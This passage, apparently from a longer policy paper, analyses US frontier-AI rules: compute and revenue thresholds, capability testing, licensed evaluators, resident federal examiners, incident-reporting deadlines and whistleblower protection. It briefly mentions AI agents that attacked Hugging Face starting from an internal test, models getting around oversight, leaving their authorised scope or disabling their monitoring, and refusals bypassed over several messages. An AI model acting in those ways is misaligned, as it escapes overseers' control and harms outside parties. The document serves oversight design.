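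The single-incident rule excludes frauds that are large only when added together. One fraud could count, because the crimes on the bill's list include theft by false pretense, but only if a model committed it without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in losses. The rule may also exclude a long campaign of small attacks, unless a court treats the campaign as one incident. The list does not include automated AI research, but that may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

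Other definitions use different thresholds. OpenAI's own April 2025 safety policy defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. CSIS notes that the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. The exact number probably matters little for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen could probably help them kill thousands. It matters more for loss of control, where the 2026 incidents fell far below any of these figures.

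### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so it can tell from its plans whether a law with a compute threshold applies. An official can check the answer against the number of chips used and the hours they ran. Other thresholds can't be applied as early and leave more room for dispute.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the same figure the EU's AI Act uses. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 set the threshold at 10^26. Utah's HB 286 did too, but it died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

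A common approximation shows what these numbers mean in practice:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active ones. For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens, the sum is

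6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Anthropic's threshold covers this model. The FRONTIER Act's does not, and would not unless the developer made the run almost three times larger.

Suppose better training methods cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year. After about 14 months, a developer could build an equally capable model with compute below Anthropic's threshold too. After two years, the developer would need only a ninth of the original compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

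Whether Anthropic's threshold would still cover the model depends on the threefold rate, which is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the slow end of that range, the model would still need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, just enough to be covered. At the fast end, it would need about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the threshold. The estimate used data up to 2023 on how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the compute needed for hacking or laboratory skills falls. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall but gives no rate.

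Training compute also misses capability that comes from other sources. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, or give a finished model more time to work on each problem, and the model's training total won't fully reflect either. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its initial training, can also use a great deal of compute that the formula leaves out. The FRONTIER Act addresses this last problem by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications.

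That fix creates a problem for small firms, because the count for a modified model also includes its original training run. Under a literal reading, a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adjusting someone else's open model could become a frontier developer because of training it did not do. A drafter could avoid this by counting only the compute each developer uses itself, but a company could then split a large run among several firms. Adding together the compute of companies under common control would close most of that loophole.

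Some bills define covered models by the dollar cost of training. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more compute, so the threshold rises in FLOP even as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

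### Company size

Most proposals pair the compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. The main terms are these:

| Proposal or law | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months |
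| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over 36 months |
| SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year in revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year |

A developer's size is a good guide to whether it can afford auditors and lawyers, which partly answers the worry that safety rules entrench incumbents, but it is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with no product can train a powerful model while earning nothing. Whether the rules cover it again depends on whether their criteria are joined by "and" or "or". Anthropic's test would cover the laboratory because of its research spending. The FRONTIER Act would leave it out of the "large" tier, where the duty to publish a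 safety framework begins, however much it spent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the public registry of developers also starts at that tier. It mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company last reported to be worth $32 billion, whose website has about 320 words.

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test counts sales from the previous year, and a newly released system has none. Unless regulators treat each new model as a continuation of the old product, the bill would miss a model in the months when the least is known about it.

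Even when a statute sets numbers, officials have to decide how to apply them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and co-authors, lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. The FRONTIER Act settles part of this in advance by counting affiliates and checking the figures on the first day of each month.

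### Measured capability

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so a small, efficient model is still covered if it is capable enough. Developers already apply such thresholds to their own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and describes capability thresholds as points at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works this way, and so does the NSA's classified benchmark, though only for hacking. Anthropic thinks a legal threshold based on capability may make sense later.

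If a law covers models based on their capabilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. If the duty to test depends on the result of the test, a developer can avoid the duty by never running the test. Results also vary with the tools testers give the model and how hard they try to draw out its abilities, so two competent testers may disagree.

Compute and capability thresholds work better together than either does alone. A developer would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and would take on heavier duties if the tests showed capabilities above a set level. The developer of a large but harmless model would only have to run one round of tests. The framework would still need a separate power to cover efficient models trained below the compute threshold.

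### A graded hazard scale

Under a single threshold, a model just above the line faces the same requirements as one far above it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated on 17 November 2026, would instead sort models into several hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It names no author or organisation, so it is unclear who in Washington, if anyone, supports it. Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

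It is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Energy Department categorizes facilities by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm would reach if it escaped. Biosafety levels depend on how easily an organism infects people, how severe the disease is, and what the laboratory does with the organism. In both cases, inspectors start from properties that scientists have studied for decades.

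The proposal contains no comparable measure for AI, and no numbers. For weapons, testers would need to know how much more often people of a stated skill level succeed with the model than without it. For cyber attacks, they could count how far the model gets through a defended network. For loss of control, which is harder to measure, they would have to estimate how often a model leaves its authorised scope during long tasks, and how often its developer notices in time to stop it. They would also need to measure the hazard with the safeguards switched off, as the nuclear categories do, because otherwise a company could get a low level by relying on safeguards that later fail.

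Six months looks too short to develop the hazard scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and objected that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations relied on methods "that do not yet exist", including metrics for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. It expected developing them to take several years. The objection is stronger for the hazard scale, which needs several reliable cut-offs instead of the single one a threshold needs. Agencies could first publish provisional levels for cyber attack, which has the most developed tests, and keep compute as the trigger for everything else until the other measurements exist.

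### Models that never leave the company

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill would probably not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a prototype that OpenAI had never released, and the attack began during a test.

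The FRONTIER Act covers internal use better. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, and its safety framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. The June draft that preceded the bill also required frameworks to address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, Roll Call reported. But the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so duties triggered by deployment still don't apply to a model that stays in-house.

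Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish a risk report every six months that includes "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". The developer decides which models are substantially riskier, and a model could do months of research before it appears in a report. This gap is serious if automated AI research is one of the listed risks, because the models doing that research may never go on sale.

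A rule that covers only "internal use" can be too narrow, because a company could argue that a model under test is not yet in use. A safer rule imposes duties at stages of development, such as the start of a large training run or the first time a model gets tools that can reach an outside network.

### Open-weight models

The administration's August framework leaves out open models. The FRONTIER Act includes them, because its definition of deployment covers making a model available for copying or modification. The Act also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is sensible, because a model that was safe on the company's own servers may be dangerous once people can download it. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and run it without monitoring. The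 assessment has to come before the release, and testers should alter the model as an attacker would.

Revenue tests work poorly for open models because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them directly. The Kill Switch Act requires $500 million in revenue from the system itself, which could exempt a very capable open model. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, so a large firm could not avoid coverage by giving a model away.

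Duties placed on developers don't bind people who later remove a model's safeguards. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power. Extending the law to suppliers would catch some people who run altered models on rented machines. It would also require cloud companies to monitor their customers more closely, and it would miss anyone who owns the hardware.

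### Terms without a definition

Several proposals use a descriptive phrase where they need a threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban "superintelligence" permanently, defining it partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That wording doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Models already beat most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so a prosecutor and a developer could both claim that the definition supports them.

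MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, again with no number. Leaving the details to an expert agency is normal, but the statute should then set a deadline for the number and say who is bound until then. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) could not establish what would count as reasonable. Courts have long experience with that word, but they usually apply it after someone has been harmed, and a rule about pathogens needs to work earlier than that.

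"Severe risk" is just as open to interpretation. METR's description of capability thresholds depends on the term, and a company that writes its own policy can decide what it means. A law that used the term without setting a figure for it would leave that decision to the company.

A definition can also leave much unsettled. The FRONTIER Act calls risk mitigation acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how to make that comparison. The bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident without defining it. Anthropic counts it only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face attack would not qualify under that heading. The bill's most important definition, which identifies frontier developers, mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions have numbers instead of letters. A judge would probably work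 out what Congress meant, but a company could use the error to contest its coverage.

### Who changes the thresholds

The FRONTIER Act gives this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years. Any change goes through ordinary federal rulemaking, with public notice and comment, and takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds, even though the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. In the worked example, the Under Secretary could find at the first review that a dangerous model needs a ninth of the compute it once did, but could only ask Congress to act.

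The restriction stops an official from extending the law to small companies that Congress meant to leave alone. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill for mandatory testing, which also starts at 10^26 operations, is stricter still. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Elected members would therefore decide whether to widen or narrow the definition, but changes could be slow. Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against overbroad discretion, but does not specify whether the agency could change them alone.

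CSIS notes that EU rules also let regulators directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. An American statute could adopt a narrow version of this power for efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. The agency could designate such a model only after it scored above a published capability level on a test. The agency would have to give the developer written reasons and a quick way to challenge the designation in court, and the designation would lapse after a year unless a new test supported it.

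## Getting reliable evidence about models: testing, auditors and incident reports

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety and security claims. An agency that wants to restrict a model has the same problem, and must also defend its evidence against a company that knows the model far better.

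### From a test result to a finding

Suppose testers report that a model completed 20 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack. An official can't do much with that number without knowing which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, how many attempts it made and what the legal threshold is. A finding records these facts and the conclusion they support, for example that this version, tested without safeguards by a published method, exceeded the legal threshold.

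The right version of a model to test depends on what the official wants to know. If the concern is theft, testers need the model as it was before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because a thief can undo that training. If the concern is misuse by customers, they need the product with its safeguards on, and permission to try to bypass them. Neither test shows whether the developer properly monitors its own AI agents, so someone also has to read internal logs and interview staff.

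A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, a process called elicitation. *The Frontier Scenario*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of a company living under the group's proposed law, gives an example. The company's own tests place a new model just below its threshold for cyber attack, but government testers with better tools find that the model is above it. Real tests can also mislead. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that Anthropic warned in November that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a harmful question at first and then answer it after the user changes the context over several messages.

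In the scenario, testers examine a model before the company uses it internally and again before its public release. The company gives 45 days' notice of internal use, and the testers have 30 days, with more time only for a stated reason. When they find that the model has crossed the threshold, the examiner in charge sends a findings letter, and the company has seven days to submit a plan to fix the problem. Internal use stops in the meantime because the company's own published policy requires it. The story was written to make the group's proposal look good, so it isn't evidence that the system would work. But it specifies who writes to whom and by when, which many real proposals leave out.

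Under the administration's voluntary framework, neither the government nor the companies have to publish test results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A hospital choosing a model therefore can't tell whether the model passed, failed or never underwent the government's review.

Drafters can choose among four ways of producing this evidence, or combine them:

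| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None | Highest, since the staff built the model | Fastest, and possible during training | Low for the state |
| Licensed private evaluators | Partial if the developer chooses and pays them | Few qualified firms exist | Slow to set up | Mostly the developer's |
| Government testing | High from the developer, lower from politicians | Secret weapons knowledge, but salaries below industry's | Depends on staffing | The taxpayer's |
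| Federal examiners inside companies | High at first, though familiarity may weaken it | Deep knowledge of one company | Continuous | A resident team for each company |

### What the companies' own policies promise

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, and California's SB 53 builds on that. Singer, Ziosi and co-authors describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while public bodies check their claims. This approach makes sense when the companies have most of the expertise. It also makes the wording of their safety policies very important, because a vague promise gives public bodies little to check.

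In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety policies of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification (how a company finds dangers), risk analysis (how much danger it will accept and how it measures that), risk treatment (its safeguards) and risk governance (who decides and who checks). Each criterion received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A statement that a company "may consider" something scored lower than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

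| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
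| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

The totals are very low, measured against a deliberately high standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison is with what companies in the same business already do. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would get 75% and the median is 20%. Most of the governance practices are ordinary, such as appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors, and need no new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

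For an enforcement agency, the weakest area is risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a company will accept before it stops. Every company scored below 25% on defining it. Many policies also leave it unclear who has the final say on a pause. Several measure a company's risk relative to its competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

The study measures what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, so a careless company with a long policy might outscore a careful one with a short policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document reporting its test results, although xAI had promised in its policy to share such results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for a policy it replaced in February 2026.

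Other graders use different evidence and get different rankings. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of company practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on an independent review panel. A law shouldn't base penalties on any of these rankings, but SaferAI's criteria would make a useful checklist for an agency writing minimum requirements for company policies.

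### Licensed private evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. That organisation's review would cover internal use as well as public release.

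The evaluator reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has seven days to say whether the fixes are adequate. The company sends the whole record to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. If the evaluator concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must file a supplementary report within seven days.

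An evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. It keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This sensibly rewards evaluators for documenting problems. The bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless evaluator could lose its licence but would rarely have to pay damages.

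Few firms can do this work yet. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator is licensed to hire one. Even if the department licensed an evaluator the day it finished the rules, the duty to hire one might not take effect until about 18 months after the Act passed, and if nobody qualified, it would never take effect. Congress would at least learn of a shortage, because the Government Accountability Office must report every year on how many evaluators exist and how independent they are.

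Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not. Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern the auditors. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment helps the state trace a bad auditor but doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

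The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing new audit duties on developers, with no delayed start date for the ban. Illinois's audits could therefore stop up to a year before the first federal compliance audit is due. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology warned of this kind of gap in her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. She proposes keeping state law in place until the federal system works.

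### Government testing with a deadline

Khan also questions why Congress would create a private industry to inspect about five companies. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to check themselves. With so few frontier developers, government testers could start sooner, would not depend on the companies' fees and could work close to the classified information that weapons tests require. She accepts that the workload may grow as companies produce more versions and internal models, which would justify a mix of public and private testing.

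OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model or delay its release past the deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If CAISI has enough staff, the developer must at least publish the findings and explain its response, but it does not face even that pressure if CAISI is overloaded.

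As a hypothetical example, if CAISI had four teams that each needed 30 days per model, it could complete about 48 evaluations a year. If developers submitted 80 models, 32 of them, or 40%, would go on sale without a completed evaluation. The real share would probably be higher, because competitors often release models within days of each other, and unused testing time in March can't be saved for models that arrive in June. A developer could also choose to submit its model in a busy month, when the evaluation is less likely to be finished.

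The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act implied funding for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year, according to Khan. She thinks computing power would be a smaller problem than salaries and secure facilities, since running a model costs far less than training one. Rules that allow faster hiring would help CAISI recruit, but it would still pay less than industry. Many qualified people have worked for the companies they would be testing, so she wants recusal rules and waiting periods between jobs.

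A deadline still has a purpose, because without one an agency could block a product by never finishing its review. Khan would give a late agency a limited extension instead of letting the model go ahead automatically. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, partly does this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more, and that deployment would generally depend on following its recommendations. But this bill also lets the developer proceed if the government runs out of time. If the NSA were too overworked to finish, it would lose a much stronger power than CAISI would, so how well it is staffed matters even more.

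Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about tests that use secret weapons research, but a lack of clearances is less of an obstacle when testers are checking whether a company follows its own rules. Senator Cantwell's framework also gives the federal government a testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

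A government agency's testing methods aren't necessarily independent of developers. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of recursive self-improvement, using data the developers supply. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but she wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Otherwise, companies could influence what counts as dangerous in results published under the government's name.

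### Examiners inside the companies

An evaluator who visits twice a year may miss a decision made between visits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November proposal for a hazard scale, would therefore station federal examiners permanently inside the companies with the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but no authority over content moderation or business decisions. The proposal compares them to the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories.

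Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a resident team of 10 to 12 people at each company, with separate visiting specialists to test the models. The residents would notice, for example, if the time spent on a safety test dropped from six weeks to two. They would also independently estimate each quarter how much AI research the company had automated, and officials could compare that estimate with the company's figure. The scenario's fictional firm is the twelfth to be covered, so the resident teams alone would need 120 to 144 people with rare skills.

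Examiners who spend years at the same company may become reluctant to embarrass it. Rotating them between companies would reduce this danger. Good access also does not ensure action. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix problems they had found. To prevent similar delays, a rule should set a deadline that starts as soon as an examiner records a serious problem.

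In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could gain experience that federal examiners would later need. But each company decides which evaluators to invite and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published that month called the commitments a step forward but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

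### Weak evaluations and their remedies

A company that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to pick the most lenient one. The FRONTIER Act forbids financial ties between a developer and its annual auditor and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The bill also lets each applicant for an evaluator's licence propose its own benchmarks and methods, so a developer could choose the licensed evaluator whose methods suit it best. Anthropic suggests that an agency rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Companies could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on a single client. Random assignment is the stronger remedy because evaluators can't win business by being lenient if developers don't choose them.

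Even an honest audit can be almost worthless if it checks only whether a company kept its promises, because a company that promises very little will pass. Stelling and colleagues describe how this could happen with xAI. A draft of the company's policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber attack. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds, so an auditor applying it would have had no breach to report. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for company frameworks and by requiring licensed evaluators to judge whether the frameworks are adequate. The evaluators' judgment is required only for very large developers, so smaller ones are audited only against their own policies and whatever minimum the Under Secretary sets.

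Redactions can hide the facts a reader would need to disagree with a report. OpenAI's blueprint lets companies withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these grounds broad enough to cover almost anything. She wants a regulator to hold the full version and someone to have the authority to settle disputes. Anthropic proposes that the evaluator read the unredacted report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. This would help even readers who never see the redacted material, but only if the evaluator is willing to criticise its client.

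The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General the full text of a licensed evaluator's report on request, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days if an official challenges a redaction in the public version. The rules for the annual compliance audit are unclear. One subsection requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication, but another allows the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to see the audit report in redacted form. A court might reconcile the two subsections, but the drafter should give both officials the full report.

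Even a good evaluator will miss things if it gets the model two days before launch. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluators to describe any material limits on their access, which at least warns the reader. Anthropic's proposal goes further by treating insufficient time or access as a violation the agency could act on. A statute could make this easier to enforce by setting a minimum number of working days to test the final version and restarting the count if the developer substantially changes it.

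### Reporting incidents

Tests happen under conditions that somebody planned, so a framework also needs reports of what goes wrong in practice. The main proposals and state laws set very different deadlines:

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Developer to an agency | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer to the Under Secretary | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer to law enforcement | 24 hours |
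| FRONTIER Act, imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluator to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if life is at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours |

A fifteen-day deadline is too long if other companies need to protect themselves from the same behaviour, but a full account within 72 hours is unrealistic because engineers may still be working out what happened. The FRONTIER Act makes the shorter deadline practical by letting developers amend their reports, so a company can send a brief warning first and add the explanation later.

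Reporting deadlines don't prevent delays in detecting an incident, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it found the evidence, well within either limit, but the damaging delay came earlier, while it was missing the warning signs. Deadlines usually start when a developer learns of an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. A framework therefore needs a separate duty to monitor agents and keep logs. The evaluator's 72-hour deadline has a similar weakness, since it starts only when the evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

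Deciding which events count is even harder. OpenAI's blueprint asks for reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which could leave out internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act's report form has a place for incidents linked to internal use, and large developers would normally send a summary of the risks from such use every three months. Neither approach works well for open-weight models, whose developers can't see what happens on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act also allows reports from the public, which could fill some of that gap, but the Under Secretary has to review only those from developers.

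The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows the risk of requiring incident reports before defining a reportable incident. Congress told companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to specify by regulation which companies and incidents counted. The agency published its proposed rule in 2024. In June 2026, four years after the Act passed, Khan wrote that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. AI incidents such as "loss of control" or "dangerous model behavior" may be harder to define, because they are much less familiar than cyber intrusions.

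An AI statute can avoid some of that delay by listing observable events that must be reported from the first day, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, a model disabling its monitoring, or an unauthorised person copying model weights. Officials would not have to decide whether any of these events was "critical". Such a list will produce some trivial reports and miss some new kinds of failure, so the agency should be able to revise it. Singer, Ziosi and co-authors identify sorting through incident information as one of California's early decisions, and a broad list makes that sorting more important.

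### Protecting people who speak up

Staff may know about a problem before any auditor does. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as saying that specific rules and new laws won't be enough without a change in culture. Robinson's account is one person's judgement of his former employer, but few outsiders could see as clearly how the company turned its test results into public claims.

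The FRONTIER Act lets anyone report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it has no section protecting employees from retaliation. Anthropic's proposal includes anonymous internal channels for employees and contractors, a ban on retaliation against people who report to the authorities in good faith, and a ban on contracts that restrict such reports. The contract rule matters most to former employees, who can't be dismissed but may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

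Khan thinks whistleblower protection is among the easiest parts of a framework to legislate, because Congress can adapt California's SB 53 and the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which protect people who report financial wrongdoing. The drafter still has to decide which disclosures the law protects, who may receive them and where an employee can bring a claim. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer on another team who happens to see the logs.

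OpenAI's blueprint would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining the term, so an employee could lose a retaliation case because a judge thought the risk was not severe enough. A better test is whether the employee reasonably believed that the company had broken the law, hidden a reportable incident or given an evaluator false information. Employees could then judge whether they would be protected before they spoke, and the protection would still cover mistaken reports made in good faith.

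## Giving a public authority the power to act, and setting penalties

A finding that a model has crossed a legal threshold can be enforced only if someone has the power to act on it. American officials need a law that lets them make a company withdraw a product they think is dangerous, and Congress has not passed one for frontier models. In 2026 the Trump administration used older laws against Anthropic in two separate disputes, and drafters can learn from both.

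### Where the power can come from

The surest source is a new statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that any federal system for approving frontier models will need one. Under what lawyers call the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Existing laws still reach parts of the problem:

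| Source of power | What it reaches | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | Whatever Congress lists, including tests and internal use | Conduct that the Constitution protects |
| Export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad, or sharing it with a foreigner in the United States | Americans' own use of a model, and most published material. Remote access is in dispute |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with a foreign interest, once the President declares an emergency | Purely domestic dealings |
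| Defense Production Act | Supplies that the government needs for defence, and information about industry | A general power to take a product off the market |
| Procurement law | What the government and its contractors buy for government systems | Sales to everyone else |
| Consumer protection | False claims about safety, and unfair practices that injure consumers | A dangerous model that its developer describes honestly and that has not yet hurt a consumer |

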